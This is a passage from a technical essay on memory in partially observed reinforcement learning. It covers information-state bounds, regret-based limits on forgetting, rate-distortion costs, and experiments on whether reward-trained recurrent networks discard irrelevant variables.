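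In the nuisance coin example, the bound on lost reward depends heavily on where the designer measures the error. An agent that stores k and forgets the lamp's flashes must treat heads and tails as equally likely. As flashes of one colour accumulate, η approaches 1 and the posterior-based bound becomes useless. The same memory has ε = δ = 0, so the AIS bound is zero.

### Learning the summary from experience

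An agent without a model of the task cannot calculate ε or δ, but it can train a network to reduce them. Subramanian and colleagues let the history pass through a recurrent network, whose memory is z, and train it with the forecasts r̂ and P̂ to minimize

(1/T) Σₜ [ λ ( Rₜ − r̂(zₜ, aₜ) )² − (1 − λ) log P̂(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) ]

The first term penalizes errors in the reward forecast. The second is large when the network assigned a low probability to the memory value that came next. It replaces the total variation distance, which is harder to compute from samples. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The paper prints the logarithm without the minus sign that minimization requires. An alternative version replaces the logarithm with the squared error between the predicted mean and the actual next memory value.

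The agent learns its policy alongside this summary, but more slowly, so the policy adapts to a nearly settled memory. In this algorithm, the reward-seeking updates change only the policy, so what the memory retains depends on the two forecasting terms.

The target of the second forecast therefore matters. The designer can have the network predict the next observation o instead of its own next memory, replacing the logarithm with log P̂(oₜ | zₜ, aₜ). Since the recurrent network already updates its memory from the observation, good forecasts of o then guarantee a small δ. But the network has to predict everything it sees. In the Tiger task with the coin, if the agent has seen three more gold flashes than silver ones, a network that forgot them gives gold a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 1 bit on the next flash, while one that stored the count has an average loss of 0.62 bits.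 Training therefore favours storing information about the coin, even though the policy never uses it. Storing it would bring no benefit if the network predicted its own next memory.

Self-prediction has a different weakness, because training also changes the target. A constant memory predicts itself perfectly and so satisfies P2, which means that only the reward term trains the network to store anything. That training signal is weak when rewards are rare. Subramanian and colleagues suggest predicting observations in such tasks, and using self-prediction when observations are high-dimensional, such as video.

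The experiments included only the observation-predicting version of the AIS agent and compared it with a recurrent network trained with PPO, a widely used method for improving a policy from experience. On the Tiger task, in runs with ten random seeds, both methods came close to the reward of a planner with the exact model. They differed more on larger tasks. In RockSample, a rover on a five-by-five grid uses a noisy sensor to decide which of three rocks to sample. The AIS agents came close to the best planning solution, while the PPO agent got stuck on a poorer policy.

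The AIS agent earned higher rewards than the comparison agent in most of eleven grid worlds with doors, keys and obstacles. It failed to learn in the two worlds with lava, where a wrong step ends the episode, and the comparison agent failed in four of the worlds with locked doors or hidden keys. These experiments, published in 2022, support prediction as a way to train a useful memory. They do not test whether a network would forget a nuisance variable, because every AIS agent had to predict its observations.

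In the grid worlds, a separate network compressed the next observation, and the main network also predicted only the mean of the result. The matching class F contains only linear functions, so an observation that is always 1 and one that is equally likely to be 0 or 2 are at distance zero. Subramanian and colleagues consider this adequate for grid worlds, where actions have predictable effects, but warn that it may fail where observations are truly random. The guarantee then gives no useful bound for any value function that depends on more than the mean.

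### Histories the agent rarely meets

A low training loss does not guarantee that ε and δ are small. Training averages errors over the histories the agent meets, whereas the theorems require a bound that holds for every history. An agent that almost always opens a door at a lead of three collects little data on a lead of six, so its forecasts there may be poor.

Two papers from 2026 link the loss more closely to what the agent encounters. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* bounds the loss for an agent that has trained for a finite time and has seen only some of the possible histories. When ε is small, the bound depends mainly on how likely the agent is to meet histories after which it has not learned to act well. If the number of distinct summaries is finite, the agent can in principle learn to act well after every history, because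 an unfamiliar history can have a familiar summary. Dropping detail can therefore improve performance in new situations, an advantage that the AIS theorems do not measure.

*Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) studies an agent that reconstructs its posterior from a window of recent observations and actions. It measures how much this reconstruction differs from the full posterior on histories produced by one fixed policy. The difference shrinks exponentially as the window grows, and the resulting bound on performance does not require the value function to be smooth everywhere. The window must include actions as well as observations because, for example, a robot that remembers seeing a wall but not which way it then moved cannot work out where it is now.

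*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) extends the AIS approach to agents that guard against the worst outcome instead of maximizing an average, and proves a similar bound. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) applies AIS theory to agents that treat an estimate of the hidden state as the true state. An appendix to *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) tightens the bound in a preliminary 2019 version of the AIS paper.

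### The best policy for a partial memory

Each of these bounds limits the loss of a particular policy. Sinha and Mahajan separate the choice of a memory from the choice of a policy that uses it, and show that choosing the policy is harder when the memory is not an information state. An agent with a partial memory may gain from choosing actions at random or from a rule that changes over time, while an agent with its full history gains nothing from random choices.

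For example, suppose a lock has two buttons and gives a reward of 1 if the agent presses left and then right. The agent has no memory, so it cannot recall what it has pressed. If it follows the same deterministic rule at both steps, it presses the same button twice and earns 0. If it picks either button with equal probability each time, it earns 0.25 on average. If its rule can differ between steps, it can press left first and right second and earn 1, as much as an agent with the full history could earn.

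The AIS method for discounted tasks looks for a single deterministic rule to use at every step. With the blank memory, such a rule has a regret of 1, even though an agent with the same memory and a clock can open the lock. The regret of a single policy can therefore overstate how much reward is lost because of the missing information.

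## Will training remove information that the agent does not need?

A designer can use the bounds on lost reward to work out which information an agent must keep and which it can drop without losing reward. The bounds do not show whether training will remove the information the agent can drop. In the Tiger task, for example, the agent must keep the count k and can forget the coin, but a trained network may still retain information about the coin.

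### What low regret forces an agent to remember

Åström's theorem shows that the posterior is enough for optimal action. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a necessary condition, that an agent with low average regret has to distinguish certain histories.

The proof treats prediction as betting. A test consists of a fixed sequence of future actions and a set of possible observation sequences. The agent bets on whether the observations will fall in that set, the actions are then carried out, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right. The bet does not affect the environment. If the observations fall in the set with probability p, the margin of the bet is m = |p − ½|, and the better bet wins with probability ½ + m.

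Let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse bet. Its chance of success is then ½ + m − 2mw. Nayebi measures regret as the fraction of the best achievable success probability that the agent loses, which comes to

δ = w × c(m), where c(m) = 4m / (1 + 2m)

Since c grows with m, an agent can't often be wrong on high-margin bets if its average regret is low.

Now suppose that the agent's bets depend on the history only through its memory. Take two histories that end in the same observation, and a test for which p is at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. If the memory is the same after both, the agent bets "yes" with the same probability q in both cases. It is wrong with probability 1 − q after one history and q after the other, so its average chance of error is ½ whatever q is. Its average regret on the pair is therefore at least c(γ)/2. If A is the probability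 that a randomly drawn pair and test are of this kind, with the two histories merged in memory, then

average regret ≥ A × c(γ) / 2

Nayebi calls such merging aliasing, and this is the no-aliasing bound.

In the Tiger task, the sounds left, right, left give k = 1, while right, right, left give k = −1. Both histories end with a sound from the left. The next sound comes from the left with probability 0.745 after the first history and 0.255 after the second, so γ is 0.245 and c(γ) is 0.658. An agent that merges the two histories has an average regret of 0.329 on this bet. If such pairs and bets make up one draw in ten, an agent that merges all of them has an average regret of at least 0.033, so an agent with lower regret must distinguish at least some of them.

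The theorem requires bets with large margins, but the agent need not be optimal or deterministic. The result is informative only if the right answer is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". Otherwise, an agent that always gave the same answer could do well without remembering anything. The bets also determine which information the agent needs. If none of them concerns the lamp, the agent doesn't have to remember the flashes. Adding bets on the colour of the next flash would require the agent to keep information about the coin.

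### Why small margins escape

When the margin is small, a wrong bet reduces the success rate only slightly. If p is 0.505 after one history and 0.495 after another, an agent that merges them loses just under 1% of its best achievable success rate. An agent with an average regret of 1% could merge every such pair, so low regret alone doesn't show that the agent distinguishes the two histories.

The same holds for any choice between two actions, not only bets. Meng and colleagues show that the excess regret is the gap in expected cost between the actions, averaged over all histories, with the gap counted as zero where the agent chooses correctly. The larger the gap, the more the agent can misjudge the costs and still choose correctly. In the Tiger task, the impatient agent that opens a door at a lead of two needs only five values of k instead of seven, and its regret is 1.17. A guarantee that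 an agent's regret is at most 1.17 therefore can't establish that it stores all seven.

An agent also doesn't need to distinguish two cases to bet well if the best bet is the same in both. The next sound comes from the favoured side with probability 0.745 at k = 1 and 0.829 at k = 2, so the agent should bet on that side either way. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to every such bet may not be enough to determine the underlying probabilities.

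The experimenter can recover these probabilities with a different kind of question. The agent chooses between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance λ of winning, and repeats this choice for K values of λ. The λ at which the agent switches to the lottery shows how likely it considers the event. If regret on these choices averages δ̄, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. A lottery with λ = 0.79 separates k = 1 from k = 2, because the agent should take the lottery at k = 1 and bet on the sound at k = 2. An agent that has to make a wider variety of choices well must keep more of the posterior.

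### Why reward alone need not erase anything

The no-aliasing bound rules out memories that are too coarse but doesn't limit what else a memory can contain. An agent that stored its complete history would satisfy it. Nayebi also shows that any two agents whose regret vanishes have the same memory up to relabelling, if each memory makes only the distinctions that the high-margin bets require. That condition already assumes that unneeded information is absent, so the result isn't evidence that training removes it.

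Reward training changes each weight in the direction that increases expected reward. Suppose reward doesn't depend on the lamp's count c, but a network writes c into its memory with strength w and reads it out with strength v. Then c adds v × w × c to the network's estimate of an action's value. Since the true value doesn't depend on c, this term is an error with mean square v²w²σ², where σ² is the variance of c.

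Gradient descent lowers this error by shrinking both weights, w at a rate proportional to v²w and v at a rate proportional to w²v. For small steps, w² − v² stays constant. If training starts at w = 1 and v = 0.5, it ends at v = 0 and w = √0.75, or about 0.87. The network no longer uses the flashes but still records them, and a probe could read them. If training starts at w = 0.5 and v = 1, it ends at w = 0, and the network no longer records the flashes. Both networks earn the same reward. Once v is zero, the gradient on w is zero too, so further training on reward neither strengthens nor erases the stored count.

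If a network never recorded the flashes, reward creates no pressure for it to start. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) warns that an agent driven only by its current reward may not acquire structure that a later task will need. So if a probe finds no information about the coin after training, that doesn't show that training removed it. The experimenter also has to probe the network before training, especially since an untrained recurrent network can already carry some of its input history.

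Lambrechts and colleagues did see information about irrelevant variables fall during training. The small model can show some decline, depending on the initial weights, but several other pressures could produce it more reliably.

### Memory size and competition

Limited memory is the most obvious reason training might remove information the agent does not need. If the memory has exactly seven possible values, optimal play in the Tiger task needs all of them to store k, which leaves no room for information about the lamp. With fourteen values, the agent could also store one bit about the lamp without losing any reward.

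A counting argument is less decisive for a neural network, because its memory consists of real numbers. The single number k + 0.01c records both counts as long as c has an absolute value below 50. Such a memory is limited by how precisely the network can write and read the number, and noise matters as much as the number of units.

Experiments with networks that learn one task after another fit the idea that small memories forget more. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared an agent with a small memory to one with a large memory. The small-memory agent more quickly forgot information that never became useful again, and the two performed similarly. In a further comparison of hidden layers with 1,000, 100, 25 and 10 units, forgetting became more beneficial as the layer shrank. These were supervised tasks, and the agents forgot earlier tasks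 rather than earlier moments of an episode.

An irrelevant signal c can interfere with a relevant signal k even when the memory has spare capacity. If k and c change the memory in perpendicular directions, a linear readout can ignore c without losing any of k. If the directions overlap, the readout has to give up part of the signal about k to cancel c. This loss is harmless when the memory is exact, but in a noisy memory the remaining signal may be too weak to read reliably. Training can reduce the interference by weakening c or by making the two directions closer to perpendicular, but only weakening c removes information.

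### Noise, activity costs and weight decay

The best test of the effect of noise comes from neuroscience. In *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks of 50 units on a task in which a colour appears, followed by a shape that is either thick or thin. The network must report whether the combination of colour and shape leads to a reward. Thickness never affects the reward. Stroud and colleagues varied the noise in each unit and a penalty on the units' squared activity, and trained ten networks at each of 25 combinations of noise and penalty.

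With little noise and a small penalty, a linear probe could easily read the thickness. Increasing either one made the thickness much harder to read, but the networks still solved the task unless both were high. The probe's accuracy never fell to chance in any of these settings.

The initial weights also mattered. When the input weights started at zero, thickness stayed nearly unreadable throughout training, but with large random starting values, every feature was readable from start to finish. This agrees with the small model above, in which the initial weights determine whether a useless signal remains.

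These networks were trained on correct answers instead of rewards, and the probe decoded the shape's thickness while the shape was still visible. The experiment therefore shows that noise and activity penalties can make a network filter out a useless input, but it is weaker evidence that they make a reward-trained agent forget something it saw earlier.

Unlike reward, an activity penalty creates pressure to erase information that the network does not use. Storing c with strength w adds w²σ² to the mean squared activity, so the penalty pushes w towards zero even when v is zero.

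Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, has the same effect on unused weights. Weights that carry k shrink too, but the reward gradient restores them. The decay can be slow. If each step removes one part in 100,000, an unused weight takes about 69,000 steps to halve. A probe can undo the shrinkage by scaling the signal back up, so the information disappears only when the signal is too small to distinguish from the noise.

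*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) describes training in general as a process in which each step reinforces some structures and then weakens all of them. A structure persists if its reinforcement is strong enough to withstand the weakening. In a reward-trained agent, information about the coin gets no reinforcement however often the lamp flashes, so on this model any steady weakening would eventually remove it.

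Evidence from language models partly supports this. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), researchers continued training a model that had seen certain examples 144 times, using four settings of weight decay. The model forgot the examples faster with stronger decay. But it forgot them faster than the accumulated decay could explain, and it also forgot them without any decay, so decay can't be the only cause. These were training examples stored in the model's weights, so the result is only an analogy for what an agent keeps in memory during an episode.

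### Paying for every bit

A designer who wants the agent to forget can make information itself costly. The natural framework is rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that studies compression with some loss. Applied to an agent with memory M and history H, the problem is

minimize I(M; H), subject to J* − J ≤ D

The agent keeps as little information about the history as it can without losing more than D in expected reward. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the rate-distortion function R(D) as the smallest number of bits that meets this limit.

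The problem can also be reversed, so that the agent minimizes its loss under a cap on information. *Subjective Distortion* (2026) uses this version for an agent whose reward depends on its past actions as well as the state. It lets the agent choose all the information it is allowed before the first step, which gives a lower bound on the loss of any real agent under the same cap.

Consider a Tiger agent that has learned for certain which door is safe and which way the coin landed. Its history then contains one relevant bit, X, and one nuisance bit, N. It must open a door using only what its memory retains. The wrong door earns 110 less than the right one, so if the agent errs with probability e, it loses 110e on average. The information in memory splits into two parts:

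I(M; X, N) = I(M; X) + I(M; N | X)

The limit on lost reward constrains only the part about X. To err with probability e, the memory must retain at least 1 − h(e) bits about X, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The part about N can be zero at any error rate. For losses up to 55, which is what guessing costs, the result is

R(D) = 1 − h(D / 110)

The agent needs one bit if no loss is allowed, 0.92 bits if a loss of 1.1 is allowed, and 0.53 bits if a loss of 11 is allowed. A memory that stores both bits gives the agent no more reward than the best one-bit memory.

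In training, a designer would usually add a penalty of β per bit to the lost reward. Storing the coin then costs β and gains nothing, so the best memory drops it for any β above zero. The relevant bit suffers as well. Minimizing 110e + β(1 − h(e)) gives

e = 1 / (1 + 2^(110/β))

A small penalty (β = 10) removes unneeded information from the agent's memory with almost no loss of reward. The agent errs about once in 2,000 episodes and loses 0.05 reward on average. A large penalty (β = 55) damages the part of the posterior that the task needs. The agent then errs in one episode out of five, loses 22 reward on average, and retains only 0.28 bits about the safe door.

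Longer tasks are harder because the agent must carry information through every step. For such tasks in linear systems with Gaussian noise, *Minimum-Information LQG Control* (2016) minimizes the rate of information the controller needs while keeping its external cost within a limit. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses limits on information to model agents that can't remember their whole history, or even a sufficient summary of it.

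These accounts all describe what an agent that economizes on memory would remember. Ordinary reward training corresponds to β = 0, where the one-bit and two-bit memories are equally good.

### The argument from Othello

Some researchers nevertheless expect reward training to remove information that a network doesn't need. One example comes from a forum discussion of networks that play the board game Othello. A network trained to play well seemed to represent the board much less faithfully than one trained only to make legal moves. On this view, a fully trained player would discard information about parts of the board that don't affect its best move, even if its designers had built a complete model of the board into it.

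If Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, the best agent would press it and would not need to know anything else about the game.

The example shows that an agent need not learn the rest of the game, but it does not show that training would remove this knowledge from an agent that already had it. The two Othello networks are not good evidence about reward either, since both learned to predict the next move in lists of games. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that many different networks can implement the same optimal policy, some with a model of the board and some with rules of thumb. The network that training produces depends on the training process and when it stops, so we cannot predict it from the optimal policy alone.

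The proponent conceded much of this for large systems. A very large general-purpose model used to control a robot would have the capacity to keep its unneeded knowledge, and would probably never train long enough to lose most of it. A small network trained to imitate that model for fast control with little compute would probably lose far more. The disagreement is therefore mostly about model size and training length, which are both easy to vary in an experiment.

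### Predictions for network size and type

If networks lose information about the coin because needed information crowds it out, a small network should lose it while a large one may keep it, even when both earn the full reward. The large network should keep most of the information it had before training, so the useful comparison is between each network's probe scores before and after training.

The timing would help to identify the cause. If crowding is responsible, the agent should lose information about the coin while it is learning to count sounds, and the decline should level off once the policy is stable. If weight decay is responsible, the information should keep declining after reward has stopped improving, and faster when weight decay is set higher. If an activity cost is responsible, the information should survive in an otherwise identical network trained without that cost.

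Whether remembering the reward multiplier helps depends on what the network is trained to output. A policy network outputs action probabilities, and remembering the card can't improve its choices. A value network predicts the reward still to come, which depends on the card. Before the first listen, a value network that hasn't stored the card does best by predicting the average, 7.74, which is off by 2.58 whichever card the agent saw. Storing the card therefore lowers the mean squared error by 6.7.

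| Network | Count k | Multiplier | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small policy network | keeps | loses | loses |
| Large policy network | keeps | may keep | may keep |
| Small value network | keeps | keeps | loses |
| Large value network | keeps | keeps | may keep |

In many agents, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates value. The two often share part of their network, and training the critic would then make the shared part encode the multiplier. The actor therefore needs its own network in this test.

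The designer should also leave out the entropy bonus, a common addition to the training objective that rewards the agent for acting at random. With a bonus of weight 1 and two actions whose values differ by 1, the best policy picks the better action with probability 0.73. If all rewards double, that probability rises to 0.88, so the agent gains by remembering the card.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) provide the closest existing evidence in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the actor and critic separate representations and compared each with a shared representation in a set of video games. The actor's representation contained 20% less information than the shared one about which game level the agent was in, while the critic's contained 35% more. The actor's also contained 23% more information about the action taken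 between two moments, while the critic's contained 48% less.

This specialization is consistent with the table, except that information about value also rose in the actor, by 37%, compared with 41% in the critic. This may be because situations that differ in value in these games often have different best actions too, so an actor that keeps what it needs for acting also picks up information about value. The multiplier would remove this ambiguity because it changes the value of every situation without changing the best action. The study also measured what the networks extract from the current screen, whereas an agent that sees the card only once has to remember it.

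## Do reward-trained networks lose their beliefs about irrelevant variables?

The most direct test of whether reward training makes a network forget a variable like the coin is a 2022 study by Lambrechts and colleagues. They added hidden variables with no effect on reward to two navigation tasks, then estimated how much information the network's memory held about these variables over the course of training. In most networks this information decreased, while information about the rest of the posterior increased. It is harder to tell how much of the decrease is forgetting, because the estimate also depends on how long episodes last and on what the network has just seen.

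### The tasks and the measurement

Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks by Q-learning and compared five designs for the memory update: the long short-term memory (LSTM), the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the minimal gated unit (MGU), the bistable recurrent cell (BRC) and a modified BRC called the nBRC. Every network had two recurrent layers with a hidden state of size 32, and they trained each design four times per task.

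In the T-Maze, an agent walks down a corridor to a junction, where it must turn up or down to find a treasure. Only the starting cell shows which way is correct. The treasure gives a reward of 4, bumping into a wall or turning the wrong way gives −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.98. Two versions have corridors of 50 and 100 steps. A third has 50 steps, and each move has a 30% chance of being replaced by a step in a random direction.

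In the Mountain Hike, an agent crosses a map and receives only a noisy measurement of its altitude. The reward at each step is the altitude relative to the summit, which is always negative, so the agent should climb quickly and keep to the ridges. In a harder version, the agent starts facing one of four directions without knowing which.

The researchers computed the posterior exactly for the mazes. Positions on the mountain are continuous, so there they used a particle filter, which represents the posterior by a cloud of possible states. They then estimated the mutual information between the memory h and the posterior b by training a separate network T to give each pair (h, b) a score. For any T,

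I(h; b) ≥ E[T] over true pairs − log E[e^T] over shuffled pairs

A true pair comes from a single moment in an episode, and a shuffled pair combines the memory from one moment with the posterior from another. If the memory contains no information about the posterior, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution and the right-hand side cannot rise above zero. Training T maximizes the right-hand side, and the value it reaches is the estimate. Each estimate used 10,000 samples from histories that the network's current policy produced.

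### Networks with more information earned more

Without irrelevant variables, both the return and the estimated information rose during training. The table gives the correlation between them. The linear coefficient measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and the rank coefficient compares only their order.

| Task | Linear, all designs | Rank, all designs | Linear, range across designs |
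|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.36 to 0.69 |
| T-Maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.80 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.43 to 0.74 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.30 to 0.67 |

The LSTM had trouble reaching a high return in the mazes, and its memory contained less information about the posterior than the other networks' memories did. In both mazes without random moves, no network with less than about 5 bits of this information reached the maximum return.

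These correlations pool measurements from different stages of training, so any two quantities that improve during training would correlate to some degree. The policy also affects the measurement directly. An untrained agent that keeps bumping into the wall at the start of the maze visits only two states, one for each position of the treasure. Its posterior then varies by at most 1 bit, so no memory could score higher. When the agent learns to walk down the corridor, it visits more states and the maximum score rises. But the policy's effect can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the GRU also rose on histories from a fully random policy, which visits the same states regardless of how well trained the network is.

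### Adding variables that do not matter

For the central test, Lambrechts and colleagues added d irrelevant variables to each task, with d equal to 1 or 4. Like the coin, these are nuisance variables, independent of the maze or mountain. Each variable starts at a random value and changes by a random step at every moment, with both drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent observes each variable with added Gaussian noise, also of variance 1.

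In both tasks, the GRU's memory gained information about the relevant part of the posterior during training and lost information about the irrelevant part. In the maze, both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. With four irrelevant variables, the memory still contained more bits about them than about the maze at the end of training. In the mountain task, the agent took longer to reach its best policy when there were more irrelevant variables.

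The other designs mostly behaved in the same way, but in the maze, the BRC's information about the irrelevant variables did not fall even when there was only one such variable. With four, neither the BRC nor the LSTM came close to the optimal return, and the BRC's information about the maze did not increase. The networks that failed to filter out the irrelevant variables may have failed at the task for that reason, or they may have learned little overall, including what to ignore. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

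The timing gives some hint of the cause. The published training settings list neither weight decay nor a penalty on activity, either of which could erase unused information. An irrelevant signal adds error to the Q estimates, though, and training keeps reducing that error after the actions are already ranked correctly. Competition for space in the network could also have contributed, since information about the maze was still rising. Comparing networks of different sizes would help test this, but all the networks in the experiment were the same size.

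### Why the maze networks remember where they are

The best networks in the 50-step maze stored about 6.5 bits of information about the posterior, which is nearly the maximum possible. When moves are not random, an ideal observer always knows the exact state. There are 102 states, because the agent can be in 51 positions and the treasure can be above or below the junction. An optimal agent visits these states equally often, so a memory can contain at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits about the posterior.

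Acting optimally requires much less information. The agent sees "up" or "down" in the starting cell, "corridor" in each of the next 49 cells and "junction" at the end. It only has to walk right until it sees the junction and then turn the way the first observation indicated, which requires remembering one bit. The memory also registers the latest observation, which shows whether the agent is at the start, in the corridor or at the junction and adds another 0.28 bits on average. A memory sufficient for acting optimally could therefore score only 1.28 bits.

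The difference is almost entirely the agent's position in the corridor. Lambrechts and colleagues do not discuss why a network would store position, but the discount factor could explain it. At position n, the value of walking on to the treasure is 4 × 0.98^(50 − n), which is 1.46 at the start, 3.92 one step before the junction and 4 at the junction. Because every position has a different value, a network must track the agent's position to estimate Q correctly. As with the reward multiplier in the Tiger task, a value-sufficient memory must keep this information, while an action-sufficient one can drop it.

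A network that forgot its position could still act correctly. Suppose its memory contained only the treasure's direction and the latest observation, and that it learned from all the corridor cells equally often. It would have to give the same estimate q for walking right in every cell. The next cell is the junction, worth 4, once in 49 times, and otherwise it is more corridor. Q-learning would therefore settle where

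q = 0.98 × (48/49 × q + 1/49 × 4)

which gives q = 2.0. The estimate for walking left would be about 1.96, and for bumping into a side wall 1.86. The network would be wrong about the value of nearly every cell and would still walk right in all of them.

Lambrechts and colleagues conclude from their 5-bit threshold that an optimal policy requires a minimum amount of information about the posterior. The calculation above suggests that the threshold comes from the training method, because the maze can be solved with 1.28 bits. In practice, a Q-network that encodes position poorly may well lose reward, because the estimates for right and left differ by only 0.04 and a small error can reverse their order.

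Almost everything in the original maze matters for estimating Q, so the maze results provide little evidence about whether a network that estimates Q drops information it doesn't need to choose actions. Only the added random walks test whether it drops information that matters for neither value nor action.

### What a falling estimate can mean

The estimated information about the random walks could fall even if the network remembered them as precisely as before. A random walk spreads out over time, so there is more to know about it late in an episode. An agent that never finds the treasure in the 50-step maze continues until the time limit of 150 steps, while an optimal agent visits its last cell before the treasure on step 51. The 6.67-bit maximum assumes that the samples come only from steps before the episode ends, so as the agent improves, the samples come from shorter walks. For a memory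 with a small, fixed error, cutting the episode from 150 steps to 51 lowers the information by about ½ log₂(150/51) = 0.78 bits per variable, or 3.1 bits for four variables.

The decline after the policy became optimal is the more convincing part of the result. Episodes had stopped getting shorter by then, so something about the memory must have changed.

It is less clear whether the networks stopped retaining past readings of the irrelevant variables or stopped encoding new ones. The agent gets a new reading of each irrelevant variable at every step, and that reading alone provides most of the available information about the variable's current value. At step 25, the value of a random walk varies between episodes with a standard deviation of about 5, while the noise in a reading has a standard deviation of 1. The latest reading therefore contains 3.1 bits about the mean of the ideal observer's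 posterior. A network that retained nothing from earlier steps could score 3.1 bits per variable, and training could lower that score by making the network ignore its newest input. Stroud and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by withholding the irrelevant readings for several steps and measuring how much information about the variables remains in memory.

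Comparing relevant and irrelevant information in raw bits is also misleading. A memory can contain at most 6.67 bits about the posterior over the maze. The posterior mean of a random walk is a real number, so a precise enough memory could contain any number of bits about it. At step 25, a memory that recorded four such means with a typical error of 1.6 would contain 7 bits about them, more than the maximum for the maze. That record would be rough, since its error is twice the ideal observer's uncertainty about each variable, which is 0.8. The finding that irrelevant information exceeded relevant information with d = 4 is therefore compatible with a network whose memory encodes its position exactly and the random walks only roughly. Lambrechts and colleagues attribute the finding to the high entropy of the irrelevant variables.

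For the maze, one can instead report the share of the available information, which is 97% for the best networks with 50 steps. No such share exists for a continuous variable, so a more useful figure would be the error of the best readout, compared with the ideal observer's uncertainty and with the error of the same readout from an untrained network.

The estimates can be too low or too high. In the 50-step maze they came within 0.2 bits of the maximum, so a weak scoring network can't have lowered them by much. In the 100-step maze the best networks reached about 7.0 of 7.66 bits, and either the memory or the estimator could account for the missing 0.66 bits. On the mountain there is no known maximum to compare with. The estimates can be too high because the inequality above holds for exact averages, but the published procedure evaluates T on the same 10,000 samples used to train it, and a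 flexible network can learn to recognise particular pairs.

Estimates of mutual information can also mislead if training shrinks a signal without removing it. In an exact memory, the true mutual information stays the same as the signal shrinks, but a trained estimator eventually fails to find the signal among stronger ones. A lower estimate therefore means that the information has become harder to recover, but not necessarily that it is gone. Garcin and colleagues used an estimator that needs no training and works from the distances between neighbouring samples, but a faint signal barely changes those distances either.

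### Smaller networks and partial beliefs

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) varied the size of the network, which the maze experiments did not. Its networks only learned to predict future reward, without taking actions, in tasks that neuroscientists had used with mice. Each trial starts with an odour, and the reward, a drop of liquid, comes 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later if it comes at all. It always comes in one version of the task but is missing from 10% of trials in the other, where the animal can't be sure after the odour that a reward is coming. With time divided into 0.2-second steps, the tasks have 25 hidden states, so the posterior consists of 25 probabilities.

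The networks were GRUs with between 2 and 100 units, and Hennig and colleagues trained twelve of each size. They compared the memory with the posterior in three ways:

- how much of the variation in the 25 probabilities a linear readout of the memory could explain on new trials;
- how well a linear decoder could identify the true hidden state, with the ideal observer's own accuracy as the upper limit;
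- how the memory changed over time when nothing happened, and in particular how long it took to return to rest after an odour or a reward.

With 50 units, the linear readout explained 61% of the variation in the version where rewards were certain and 67% in the other, up from 38% and 41% before training. Training made the memory more like the posterior, but about 60% of the final score was there from the start. Much of the irrelevant information in the maze networks may also have been in memory before any learning.

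Networks with only two units learned to predict reward accurately, and their reward prediction errors closely matched those of a model that first computed the exact posterior. But a linear readout recovered much less of the posterior from these small networks, and a decoder was worse at identifying the hidden state. Both scores improved as the networks grew. By these two measures, the small networks held a partial belief that was sufficient for the task, while larger networks kept more of the posterior than the task required.

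The measures may exaggerate the difference, because a linear readout from two units can reproduce at most two independent patterns of variation. In the version with guaranteed rewards, the posterior depends only on which event came last and how long ago, so two numbers could in principle determine all 25 probabilities, even though a linear readout could not recover them. The third measure does not depend on a readout. A network that tracks the posterior should take longer to return to rest after an odour than after a reward, because a reward can come as late as 14 steps after an odour, while the next odour can come as soon as 10 steps after a reward. Trained networks of every size showed this difference, and untrained ones did not.

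The third measure also shows how long the networks took to forget an odour. In the version where rewards are sometimes omitted, an odour has no bearing on the future after 14 steps without a reward, and most networks trained on that version returned to rest at about that point. In the version with guaranteed rewards, training never included a wait of more than 14 steps. Networks trained on that version varied more in how long they took to return to rest, and all of them took longer than any network from the other version.

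Networks did not need to forget the odour on time to predict reward. Hennig and colleagues also built networks with fixed random memories and trained only the readout. The best of these predicted reward nearly as well as the fully trained networks, although an odour affected their memory for about 200 steps. Training may not have erased the odour from the fully trained networks, because they responded only briefly to each event before training. It may instead have built a memory of the right length without shortening a longer one.

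The results on size support the idea that small networks keep less of the posterior. But none of these tasks contains a nuisance variable, so the results don't show whether small networks drop the irrelevant parts first. Adding the coin's lamp to the odour task and comparing networks of 2 and 100 units could test this.

### Agents that learn a policy directly

Lambrechts and colleagues expected similar results from policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy itself to increase reward. They reasoned that a policy's value function approaches the optimal one as the policy improves. This is a good argument about a critic, but an actor in the maze could act well using only the treasure's direction and the latest observation.

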